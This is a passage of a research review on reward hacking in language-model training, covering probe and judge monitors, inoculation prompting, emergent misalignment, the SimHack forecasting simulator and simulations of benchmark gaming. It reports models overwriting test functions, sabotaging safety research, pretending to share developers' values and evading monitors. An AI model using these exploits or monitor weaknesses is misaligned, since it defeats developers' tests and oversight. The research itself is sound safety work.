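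Probe settings with nearly the same accuracy can behave very differently, as the medical probe shows. Lowering its threshold raised the share of hacks it caught from 18% to 75% and the share of innocent answers it flagged from 10% to 48%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 62% to 61%. A developer choosing between the two settings by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the one Wong and colleagues used in the successful design.

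The biography results were weaker. The probe had caught 68% of the hacks in earlier examples, but it caught only about 30% of those that appeared during training. Using easier biographies and dropping flagged answers made the probe's results slightly worse, contrary to what the coding results had suggested.

The improved judge did much better, but its 86.2-point reduction covers only extreme cases. A biography counted as a hack only if its accuracy was below 0.20 and its detail score was above 0.70. The judge eliminated these biographies, but average accuracy still reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 after training without the flaw.

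The general advice to use stronger judges and lower thresholds carried over to both new tasks, but the advice about probes did not do so reliably. All three tasks used the same 4-billion-parameter model, which answered without writing out its reasoning. The researchers found no remedy that fully stopped hacking without reducing performance.

### Changing what the exploit teaches

These remedies all try to prevent the hack, but a developer might also worry about what else a model learns from hacking. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), using coding environments from the training of Anthropic's own models. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack there also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' values.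 Researchers call this spread from one narrow bad behaviour to many others *emergent misalignment*.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed how the instructions described the exploit. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the model still learned to hack but didn't become misaligned more broadly. A likely explanation is that a model learns less about breaking rules when it is rewarded for something it has permission to do. If so, a feedback rule's effects depend on both the score and how the instructions describe the rewarded behavior.

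Jose and Stastny reproduced this result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program couldn't earn the reward, and told it about possible hacks. In five runs without inoculation, the models that learned to hack became more misaligned. With inoculation, the models that learned to hack had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to.

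The researchers also tried to give the model the same idea before the training run, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then agreed with this view, even under hostile questioning. After learning to hack, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models that had read no such documents and received no inoculation prompt. Questioning the model beforehand would have predicted the opposite result, so in this case only the training run could show the documents' effect.

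Inoculation may also hide a problem instead of removing it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models hacked nearly all the time when the prompt included a special line from training and almost never once the researchers removed it, because the behaviour had become tied to the wording. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that inoculated models could behave well on ordinary questions but badly when a prompt resembled the training prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. They mostly tested models trained on example answers instead of with reinforcement learning. The effect was weaker but still present when a model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

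A team testing inoculation therefore needs to evaluate each model under ordinary prompts, the training prompt, and harmless prompts that resemble it, because the results can differ widely. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code in the mix, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in a code format.

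Other attempts to reproduce the spread of misalignment have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models often learned to hack but did not consistently become misaligned. Much of the misalignment came from one test, in which a model could frame a colleague for breaking the law. The paper's inoculation results seemed to conflict with Anthropic's, though Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error margins made those results hard to interpret.

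### Planted flaws and unplanned ones

Part of the disagreement may come from how the models learned about the exploits. MacDiarmid and colleagues, Jose and Stastny, and Golechha and colleagues all gave their models information about the exploits in prompts or documents. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov instead trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments and let the models find the exploits themselves. Both models came to hack frequently, and this behavior partly carried over to new environments, but the researchers found essentially no broader misalignment.

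They also tried the reverse of inoculation, with prompts that called hacking unsafe and completely unacceptable. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, and the models still showed no broader misalignment. This counts against the idea that rewarding a model for disobedience is enough to make it misaligned.

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model told about "reward hacking" may learn it as a single character trait, whereas a model that discovers many different exploits may learn only a set of tricks. But their experiment can't isolate this cause, since their models, environments and training methods also differed from Anthropic's. Both models were capable of becoming misaligned, as they did after training on bad example answers.

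Planted flaws also tend to be easier to find than unplanned ones, for instance when the prompt names the function that runs the tests. Often, one exploit works on every problem. Such an exploit is easier for a model to memorize and for a monitor to learn to recognise than several exploits that each work only some of the time.

Tests of finished models show that the result depends strongly on the choice of flaw. Roth and colleagues planted their flaws in text games, while Prasad and colleagues planted theirs in the data, for example by including near-copies of the test cases in the training set. The table compares four models that appear in both studies.

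| Model | Hack rate in Roth and colleagues' games | Hack rate in Prasad and colleagues' data tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 62.2% |

The studies count hacks differently, so their absolute rates are not directly comparable, but their rankings of the models also differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked about half as often as Kimi K2.5 in the games and more than three times as often in the data tasks. Kimi K2.5 often recorded no experiments in the data tasks. Counting only each model's runs with at least one recorded experiment raises Kimi K2.5's rate to 46.8%, which is still the lowest of the four models. A ranking of feedback rules could also change with the flaw, so a comparison based on one planted flaw is weak evidence about other flaws.

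There is some evidence that ordinary training also encourages reward hacking. Thaman compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training but much less emphasis on reinforcement learning afterwards. On the same tasks, R1-Zero exploited shortcuts 13.9% of the time and V3 0.6%. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

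A planted-flaw test is more informative if the team uses several different kinds of flaws, adjusts the rule on some, and reserves the rest for the final comparison. The team should also read a sample of high-scoring answers for exploits that nobody planted. Yudelson and Ivanov varied the tests in one environment so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but both models still found one.

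## Forecasting a training run from smaller runs

To compare remedies in a flawed coding environment, researchers have to train a model many times under each remedy. If they also vary the order of the problems, the size of each update or the number of rollouts, they soon have too many combinations to train. SimHack, which Deng and colleagues developed at Google Research, forecasts when hacking will take over under a combination that nobody has trained yet.

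A *recipe* is a combination of the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. SimHack learns from a few complete *reference runs* on a small model, then simulates other recipes, including ones for a larger model. No language model writes answers during the simulation.

### How SimHack works

SimHack doesn't represent the model's parameters. For each training problem, it stores the chances that the model's next answer will be correct, a hack, or something else. A simulated run has five steps:

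1. Before training, the real model answers every problem many times (1,024 times in the main experiments). The results give the starting chances.
2. The recipe determines which problems come next, and SimHack draws answers to them at random. With 16 rollouts and chances of 20%, 2% and 78%, it might draw three correct answers, no hacks and thirteen others.
3. Each drawn answer receives an advantage, calculated as in GRPO.
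4. SimHack updates the chances for every problem, including problems that weren't in this batch.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the run ends, and SimHack records the onset of hacking.

Repeating the simulation 100 times with new random draws gives a range of onset steps.

The update in step 4 changes *log-odds* instead of changing the chances directly. Let *c* be the natural logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of an "other" answer, and let *h* be the same for hacking. The chance of hacking is then

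e^h / (1 + e^c + e^h),

and the chance of a correct answer has e^c on top instead. For each problem, SimHack updates the log-odds of each behaviour with three equations, in which a prime marks the new value:

g = A · Δ + b

M′ = β · M + (1 − β) · g

Δ′ = Δ + ρ · M′

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | How far training has moved these log-odds since the start, when Δ is 0 |
| b | The direct push from this step's answers |
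| A | How much this step's answers amplify the earlier movement, or reverse it if A is negative |
| g | The total push at this step |
| M | A running average of the pushes, which starts at 0 |
| β | The share of the old average that carries over, a learned number between 0 and 1 |
| ρ | The step size, which follows the recipe's learning rate |

A and b let answers to one problem affect the others. Each pair of a problem and a behaviour (correct or hacking) has a short list of numbers for the influence it sends and another for the influence it receives. SimHack multiplies each answer's sending list by that answer's advantage, averages the results over the batch, and combines this average with every receiving list. A complete table of influences among 992 problems and two behaviours would have nearly four million entries, too many to estimate from a few runs. With eight numbers per list, for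 example, there would be only about 32,000 to estimate.

SimHack fits these numbers by predicting the model's behaviour at every step of the reference runs and adjusting the lists and β to make the observed answers as likely as possible. It then keeps the fitted numbers fixed in all later simulations.

### An illustrative run

Suppose a model starts with 20% correct answers, 2% hacks and 78% other answers. Suppose also that each training step raises the log-odds of a correct answer relative to an "other" answer by a constant 0.2, and those of a hack by a constant 0.5. In SimHack, these increases would vary with the answers sampled.

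| Step | Correct | Hacking | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| 4 | 32% | 11% | 57% |
| 7 | 36% | 29% | 35% |
| 9 | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| 10 | 28% | 57% | 15% |

At step 10, the odds of hacking are 0.02/0.78 × e⁵, or about 3.81, and the odds of a correct answer are 0.20/0.78 × e², or about 1.89, both relative to "other". The chance of hacking is therefore 3.81 / (1 + 1.89 + 3.81), or 57%. It was 47% at step 9, so the onset is step 10.

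The share of correct answers rises until step 7 and then falls, although correct answers become more common relative to "other" answers throughout. If every hack succeeds, the share of answers that earn the full reward grows steadily from 22% to 85%, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the run was successful.

### Why hacks can outgrow correct answers

The made-up case assumes that hacking grows faster than correct answers, but the reward alone doesn't explain why it would. In the coding environment, correct programs and successful hacks both earn 3.5, so GRPO gives them the same advantage.

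*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a general formula for a grader that makes mistakes and awards a reward of 0 or 1. The average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad answers by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward and

J = 1 − (share of good answers rejected) − (share of bad answers accepted).

A grader with a moderate rate of random errors has a positive J, so training still favours good answers. But if every bad answer is a successful hack, the grader accepts them all. If it also accepts every correct answer, J is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, and training favours neither good nor bad answers.

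If both log-odds in the made-up case rose equally, there would always be ten correct answers for every hack. Even after all other answers had disappeared, hacks would make up only 2/22 of the total, or 9%, and hacking would never reach onset. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) compares this kind of training to a filter that removes rejected answers without changing the relative proportions of the accepted ones. Unlike the filter, ordinary training steps favour whichever accepted answer is already more common, which in this case would help the correct answers.

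Hacks probably get ahead because one model learns from all the problems together. Overwriting `run_tests()` looks much the same on every problem, so rewarding it once makes it more likely on all of them, while a correct program for one problem helps less with the next.

Li and colleagues tested this idea on a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems discouraged each wrong answer. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, not clearly different from the start. Tripling the learning rate made it rise by 60 percentage points. Giving every problem its own copy of the model removed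 the difference between shared and isolated errors.

The experiment supports this mechanism well, but the researchers taught the model the wrong answers beforehand, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the learning rate. The experiment also suggests fixing a grader error that affects all problems before fixing isolated errors. The researchers compared these two repairs, each of which removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. The model ended with 98.7% accuracy when they repaired the shared error and 90.9% when they repaired the isolated ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap widened to 38 points.

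### How accurate the forecasts were

Deng and colleagues' 325 real runs covered 33 recipes and took about 9,000 hours on graphics processors (GPU-hours). Most used the run_tests() flaw, and the rest used a grader that accepted any program that passed the examples printed in the problem, so the model could pass by memorising those examples.

In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters. They then used it to forecast training runs of Qwen3-4B, which has about seven times as many, under eight recipes. The recipes varied the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. Each recipe had ten real runs, none of them used for fitting. For comparison, they also used five of each recipe's runs to predict the median onset of the other five, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

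| Forecast | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulation can forecast onset better than five real runs can because onset varies so much by chance. The 23.5% is the typical difference between two groups of five runs of the same recipe. SimHack's forecast varies less because it comes from 100 simulated runs and from numbers fitted to ten reference runs together. The comparison therefore partly measures how unreliable five runs are, and a team that did many more real runs would eventually get a better estimate from them than from the simulation.

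For the recipe with a lower learning rate, both methods had zero error, probably because most real and simulated runs never reached onset, and the researchers count such runs as reaching it at the last step. The forecasts were correct, but including them lowers the average error. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

The evidence is weaker for choosing a safe stopping point, which depends more on the earliest onsets than on the median. The researchers also forecast the step by which a fifth of runs would reach onset, and scored the forecasts with an error measure that penalises late forecasts more heavily than early ones. SimHack's error was 0.079 and that of the five real runs was 0.083, though the real runs did better on three of the eight recipes.

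The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 each. The simulations take almost no compute, but measuring the starting chances requires about a million answers from the larger model, the number that 4,000 ordinary training steps would produce. Generating answers takes less compute than training on them, but a team should still budget for it.

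### What the starting rate can predict

A simpler forecast would use only how often the model hacks before training. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that hosts AI training, asked a one-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word in each run. "Midnight" started in 1.6% of stories and reached half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100.

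The starting rate worked well here because only the rewarded word changed and the model and recipe stayed the same. Even so, the log-odds of "midnight" rose by an average of 0.23 per step, compared with 0.13 for "copper". Chance may explain much of the gap, since at the starting rate about two thirds of batches of 128 stories would contain no "copper" to reinforce.

SimHack can reproduce this waiting period because it draws answers at random. Random sampling also helps explain why Deng and colleagues found that hacking could start earlier with more rollouts per problem. A hack with a 0.1% chance per rollout has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 rollouts and a 6.2% chance in 64.

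### The order of the problems and the mix of problems

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose an order for the same set of problems. They designed orders by hand to delay hacking, simulated them, and trained models with the four that looked best. For comparison, they trained with a random order, an order with the easiest problems first, and two orders that put the problems most prone to hacking first or last.

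Onset came 96.6% later on average with the four chosen orders. The share of correct programs before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay didn't slow learning. Across all eight orders, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

The size of the delay depends partly on the comparison group, which includes the easiest-first order, where hacking started relatively early. A team that normally uses a random order would need to know the delay relative to that order. The researchers had also designed their orders to delay hacking, even before SimHack ranked them. Training with some of the orders SimHack ranked low would show how much its ranking contributed to the delay.

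The result for the easiest-first order seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems made hacking rarer and later. But Wong and colleagues changed the mix of problems and kept the order random, whereas Deng and colleagues reordered the same problems.

For example, suppose half the problems in a set are easy, with a 40% chance that the model solves each one, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. In random order, about 21% of attempts succeed in a typical batch. If the easy problems come first, the success rate is 40% in the first half of the run and 2% in the second. The average is still 21%, but a hack that appears in the second half has almost no correct answers to compete with. If the team instead replaces half of the hard problems with easy ones and keeps the order random, the success rate in a typical batch rises to about 30.5% throughout the run.

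Both findings therefore fit the explanation that hacking takes over when correct answers become scarce in the current batches. Wu and Tang's experiment, which limited how many correct answers could influence each update, also supports it. A direct test would train on an easier and a harder problem set, using each set once in random order and once with the easiest problems first. If the explanation is right, putting the easiest problems first should make hacking start earlier, but by less on the easier set, because its last problems are not as hard.

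Developers have good reasons for starting with easy problems. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) found in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* that moving gradually from easy to hard tasks improved reasoning, and that the easy tasks had to be phased out to prevent overfitting. Phasing them out would also concentrate the hard tasks at the end. Keeping some easy problems in every batch might be a reasonable compromise, and a simulator could compare different amounts with little compute.

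Problems can also be too easy. In another experiment, Prime Intellect rewarded a model for following writing rules and, secretly, for using the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half of its answers after 38 steps. When it had only one rule, which it always satisfied, reaching that level took 47 steps. With seven rules and partial credit, the model could keep improving at following the rules, and "silver" took 77 steps to reach half of the answers.

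The secret word earned a reward on top of the reward for good writing, so once every answer followed the rules, the model could increase its reward only by using the word. In the coding environment, a hack earns no more than a correct program, so hacking can't increase the reward on a problem the model always solves. Before making problems easier, a team should check whether the reward for exploiting the flaw adds to the reward for honest work or replaces it.

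### Earlier simulators and other forecasts

SimHack's update equation resembles one from Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*. They predicted a model's *loss*, a measure of its error, on a test example after each training step:

new loss = α × old loss + β,

where α and β depend on the training examples in that step. If two examples each halve the loss, the one that comes first lowers it from 100 to 50, and the next lowers it from 50 to 25. Methods that give each example one fixed score can't represent this effect of order. The simulator's accuracy varied widely, with rank correlations between predicted and real final losses of about 0.89 on two tasks in one set-up and 0.38 on a third task with a different model and training method.

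Simfluence learns separate numbers for each training example, so it can't handle new examples. *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by calculating the numbers from each example's text. SimHack, like Simfluence, uses separate numbers for each problem. It mainly adds random sampling of answers, which reinforcement learning requires because the model trains on answers it writes itself.

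Another way to forecast a run is to extrapolate from its beginning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of mathematics problems a model solved during the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run. The curve closely predicted the run's results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But a similar curve fitted to the reward would miss a change like the one in the illustrative run, where the reward rises smoothly while hacking takes over. Khatri and colleagues also found that training methods that look better with little compute can be worse with a lot, which is a reason for caution about any forecast based on small runs.

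In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the runs' settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means perfect, the best model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves and 0.43 on noisy reward curves. No method reliably identified failing runs in advance. Showing the models related runs cut the error on loss curves by 39%, which suggests that related runs help with forecasting more generally.

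### Where SimHack's forecasts apply

Deng and colleagues used short Python problems in every run, and all eight recipes in the main test had the run_tests() flaw. Both models belong to the same family and answered without writing out their reasoning. A much larger model might discover exploits that never appear in the reference runs, and SimHack would have no data on how those exploits spread.

SimHack also needs a working hack detector, because every recorded answer must be labelled as correct, a hack or something else before the simulator can be fitted. An exploit that nobody recognises would be put in the wrong category, so SimHack can forecast the growth of known hacks only. The reference and target runs must also draw on the same pool of problems, because the simulator has no fitted numbers for a new problem.

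These forecasts covered changes to the recipe but not to the reward, which is an important limit for testing feedback rules. Rewards enter the simulation through the advantages, so in principle a team could add a monitor penalty and simulate the result. But the model might respond with new hacks that evade the monitor, and a single category for hacking can't distinguish these from hacks the monitor catches. A team would probably need reference runs with the monitor in place, and should check the forecasts against real runs before relying on them.

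SimHack can still help such a team plan its experiments. A researcher comparing remedies needs hacking to appear reliably when there is no remedy, whereas a developer training a model for release wants a recipe that delays it. The researcher can simulate many recipes to look for one where hacking starts early in nearly every run, then use it for a shorter real experiment.

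## Simulating the companies, evaluators and regulators that set the rules

The sandboxes described so far take the developer's aims as given. But institutional rules also influence those aims, through scores, funding, audits and fines. This feedback is slow, and it is hard to study because outsiders can't see how a company divides its research budget and nobody can rerun the past three years under a different benchmark policy. Researchers therefore simulate the organisations involved.

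### Coded rules and language models as players

An *agent-based model* simulates many decision-makers, called agents, to show what their interactions produce. Social scientists have used these models since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling showed how simple rules about neighbours could lead to a segregated city. In models of AI governance, one agent usually stands for a whole organisation or a large group of users, unlike the simulated users in earlier sections.

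*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a very small model of this kind. Users either trust an AI system or don't, developers either comply with safety rules or don't, and regulators are either strict or lenient. Strict regulators use more resources but benefit when they catch a developer breaking the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that being strict uses 1 unit of resources and each catch brings a benefit worth 4. Being strict is then worthwhile only while more than a quarter of developers break the rules. If enforcement pushes the share below a quarter, the regulator has a reason to relax, and breaking the rules may become profitable again.

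Anyone can work through a model this small on paper and see why it gives its result. Researchers can code the agents' choices, or describe each role to a language model and let it choose, as that paper does. A language model can react to events nobody wrote a rule for, such as a news story about a rival, but its choices are much harder to explain.

### A market with six developers

The simulation by Dave and colleagues uses both methods. It contains six AI developers (called "providers"), an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 consumer segments. The segments combine 17 uses, such as software development or hospital work, with three ways of choosing a product, such as trusting leaderboards or relying mostly on experience. A run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month.

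The simulation describes each developer's model with six numbers between 0 and 1, which measure reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and *agentic* capability (using tools to carry out tasks with several steps). Each benchmark has six weights that add up to 1. To score a model, the simulation multiplies each capability by its weight, adds the results, and includes a little random noise. The evaluator publishes each developer's best score so far. Consumers also have six weights, which represent their needs.

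Each round runs as follows:

1. Each developer divides its budget between research, safety and product work.
2. Its model improves. The developer aims 80% of its research at what it believes the benchmarks reward and 20% at what it has learned about consumers' needs.
3. The evaluator publishes new scores. Developers compare them with the scores they expected and revise their beliefs about the benchmark weights.
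4. Safety incidents occur at random, less often for developers that spend more on safety, and the news outlet covers the month's events.
5. Consumers stay or switch, the regulator may step in, and funders distribute money. Market share and funding then determine each developer's next budget.

The simulation restricts what the players know:

| Information | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Published scores, the leaderboard and market shares | Everyone |
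| A developer's strategy and its beliefs about the benchmarks | That developer |
| True capabilities, benchmark weights and consumers' true satisfaction | Only the simulation |

In the main version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the developers, the funders and the regulator, while the consumers and the news outlet follow coded rules. In a second version, which is far cheaper to run, every player follows coded rules. Dave and colleagues ran the main version with ten seeds per condition and the second with 50.

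By design, the 13 benchmarks measure a different mix of skills from the one consumers need. Their average weight for reasoning is 0.26, compared with 0.18 for consumers, and their average weight for communication is 0.17, compared with 0.27 for consumers at the start. A developer that follows the scores will therefore build a model that reasons better and communicates worse than its customers would like.

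The main outcome is the *score–satisfaction gap*, which is a model's published benchmark score minus the average satisfaction of its consumers. The average gives more weight to consumers whose needs resemble what the benchmark measures. A positive gap means the score makes the model look better than those consumers find it.

### Keeping the benchmark questions private

When an evaluator publishes its questions, developers can train on them or on similar ones and raise their scores without improving their product. Many evaluators therefore keep some or all questions private. The simulation has no individual questions, so it represents a private benchmark by changing the six weights to reward a somewhat different mix of skills from the public one. The private benchmark's results appear only every third round.

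Dave and colleagues compared runs in which all 13 benchmarks were public with runs in which all were private. With language models as players, the gap narrowed on ten benchmarks and widened on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten seeds. With coded players, the gap changed in the same direction on every benchmark except Adversarial Robustness, where the change was close to zero in both versions.

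The Clinical Reasoning benchmark, which mostly measures knowledge despite its name, shows how privacy can backfire. In the table, the public weights come from the simulation. The capabilities and private weights are made up, but the private weights differ from the public ones by about as much as in the simulation.

| Skill | Capability | Public weight | Private weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
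| Knowledge | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Other four skills | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Score** | | **0.588** | **0.621** |

If the matching consumers' satisfaction is 0.57, the gap grows from 0.018 to 0.051, although the model hasn't changed. The private version moves 0.22 of the weight from knowledge to reasoning, where the model is 0.15 better, and 0.22 × 0.15 = 0.033. In general,

change in score = sum of capability × (private weight − public weight)

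over the six skills.

The models are better at reasoning because the 13 benchmarks together give it more weight than knowledge, so developers direct more of their research toward it. At the start of a run, average reasoning and knowledge are nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.43, so the same change in weights would raise the score by only about 0.003.

The effect is reversed for a benchmark that already measures mostly reasoning, such as Advanced Math. Its private version gives less weight to the models' strongest skill, which lowers the score and brings it closer to consumers' satisfaction.

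Whether a benchmark widens can also depend on which others are in use. When Dave and colleagues added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the coded runs, presumably because developers then invested more in knowledge. Instruction Following widened in every set the researchers tried.

### What the checks support

In one check, the benchmarks were private but their weights stayed the same. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40% to 70% of seeds, which is close to chance. The main result therefore comes from the change in weights, not from the delay and noise in private scores. In this simulation, privacy has no consistent effect unless the private questions reward a different mix of skills.

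Dave and colleagues also scored the models from the end of the coded runs under both sets of weights. This reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks and accounted for 93% to 96% of its size. The models themselves hardly differed between the public and private runs.

This limits what the experiment shows about feedback. Reasoning pulled ahead of knowledge whether or not the questions were private, so benchmarks did influence what developers trained for, but making the questions private changed the scores and barely changed the training. Developers played by language models might respond more strongly, but the rescoring didn't cover them. Their instructions also described private benchmarks neutrally, so nobody has tested a developer told to work out the private weights and train for them.

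The coded and language-model players were likely to agree because both versions use the same scoring formula, which produces nearly all of the effect in the coded runs. Their agreement is therefore limited evidence. It does show that the result doesn't depend on how a language model reacts to the word "private", because the coded players can't read that label. Runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with three seeds each, also produced the same general pattern.

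The result also depends on whose satisfaction is counted. In the Clinical Reasoning example, if satisfaction were 0.61 instead of 0.57, the gap would go from about −0.02 to +0.01, so the same change in weights would shrink the gap. When Dave and colleagues measured the gap only against consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks moved from one group to the other. The split of ten and three therefore applies to one particular mix of consumers.

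### Which assumptions have data behind them

Dave and colleagues sort the assumptions behind this result into three groups. *Calibrated* assumptions fit outside data, *anchored* ones have evidence for their general form, and *stipulated* ones are the researchers' own choices.

| Status | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Calibrated | Private scores appear every three months, based on how often eight developers improved their best results on 20 benchmarks |
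| Anchored | The starting capabilities, the division into six skills, the intended difference between public and private weights, and which needs matter most in each profession |
| Stipulated | Each benchmark's weights, the skills that gain weight in its private version, the exact consumer needs, the incident rate, and how funders respond to scores |

The reporting delay is the only calibrated assumption, and it proved unimportant in the check with unchanged weights. The result depends mainly on the benchmark weights and how they change in private, both of which the researchers wrote by hand. Even the anchored difference between public and private weights came out smaller than intended. The target similarity was 0.85, where 1 means an identical mix of skills, but the typical private benchmark came out at 0.91.

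In the simulation, scores can become more misleading if private questions give more credit to skills that developers have already over-trained. The simulation provides no evidence that any real medical benchmark has this problem.

### Paid attempts, audits and disclosure

The same simulation can test other rules. In a small trial, Dave and colleagues let the evaluator sell early information about new benchmarks. It could also sell extra attempts at its benchmarks, with only the best result counting. They had in mind Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Extra attempts raise a score even when the model is no better. If the noise in scores follows a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's true level.

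The researchers ran this trial with only two seeds for the language-model players. The average gap between score and satisfaction grew in both, by 0.011 and 0.008, as expected. The effect on competition is unclear. Market concentration (the sum of squared market shares) fell by 0.029 with language models but rose by 0.041 in 30 coded runs, and the rise could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.20).

Two seeds are far too few for a question about market shares. Across 50 language-model runs of the main experiment, one developer, Orion Labs, finished with anywhere from 7% to 81% of the market. Its share depended heavily on when it had its first critical safety incident. An early incident could stop it from building a large share, while after a later one it lost customers but could win some of them back. Pairing runs by seed is especially useful here because both policies then face the same early incidents.

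They also describe tests of audits and disclosure but have not run them. In the audit test, a developer would promise to spend a certain share of its budget on safety, and the regulator would check later and penalize a broken promise. In the disclosure test, developers would have to publish part of their research plans or internal test results. The existing runs can't replace these tests. The regulator in those runs can order an audit, which slows the developer's research by 15% for three rounds, but it can't block a release. Removing the regulator had no reliable effect on market concentration.

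An audit test would also need changes to the players. The instructions for the language-model developers never mention the regulator's actions, so a developer notices a penalty only through its effects on the business and can't be deterred by the threat of one. The coded developers do respond to penalties. They move two percentage points of their budget from research to safety for each recent intervention against them, up to six points. But a test with these players would mostly reproduce the deterrence the researchers assumed when they wrote that rule.

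In a better test, the developers would know the likelihood of an audit and the penalty for breaking a promise, and both would be varied. The test would need a comparison run with audits but no penalties, to separate the effect of punishment from the effect of being watched. It should also use several language models, because the differences between them could easily hide the effect of an audit. Developers played by Claude Opus 4.6 spent about 20% to 24% of their budgets on safety, while those played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 spent 26% to 32%.

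### Can anyone validate a simulated company?

Agent-based models were hard to validate long before language models, because a modeller can choose from so many rules and settings to make a model match almost any data. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, argue that language models often make the problem worse. Nobody can fully trace why a language model made a particular choice, the same input can produce different choices, and the model may stereotype social groups.

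A review of 35 studies that used language models as interacting agents found that fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. Roughly half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, but they often compared the wrong thing. For example, a study of how a social media algorithm affects its users might check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, even though the result depends on what people share and how they react. Most studies also reported a single run.

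Cost partly explains this. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation with 100 agents would make 100,000 calls to a language model, which would cost about $5 with a very cheap model. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats of every combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000.

One test by Dave and colleagues shows that a believable explanation can prove little. They inserted a news story about an open-source developer that had matched its leading rivals at a tenth of the training cost. In one run, four of the five other developers responded by raising research's share of their budgets by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three repeats, the changes ranged from a cut of 8 points to a rise of 4. The developers' written reasoning echoed the story every time, so someone who read only that reasoning would have expected a much more consistent response.

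A language model may also have read about the effect that a simulation is meant to find. Articles on companies gaming benchmarks are common, and a simulated company that does so may be repeating them. To guard against this, Dave and colleagues gave their companies invented names and kept words such as "gaming" out of the instructions. The coded players offer stronger protection because they have no training data to repeat, and they still produced an effect in the same direction on 12 of 13 benchmarks. But they work only when simple rules can represent the choice under study. A company that decides whether to mislead an auditor would be much harder to code.

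The usual reply to this criticism is that such simulations generate hypotheses rather than forecasts. Dave and colleagues make claims only about the direction and order of effects, and present the size of each effect as a product of their settings. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) similarly proposes limiting claims to broad patterns in group behaviour when the simulated agents vary less than real people do. Larooij and Törnberg accept part of this reply, suggesting that these models may be most useful early in developing a theory, alongside more conventional methods.

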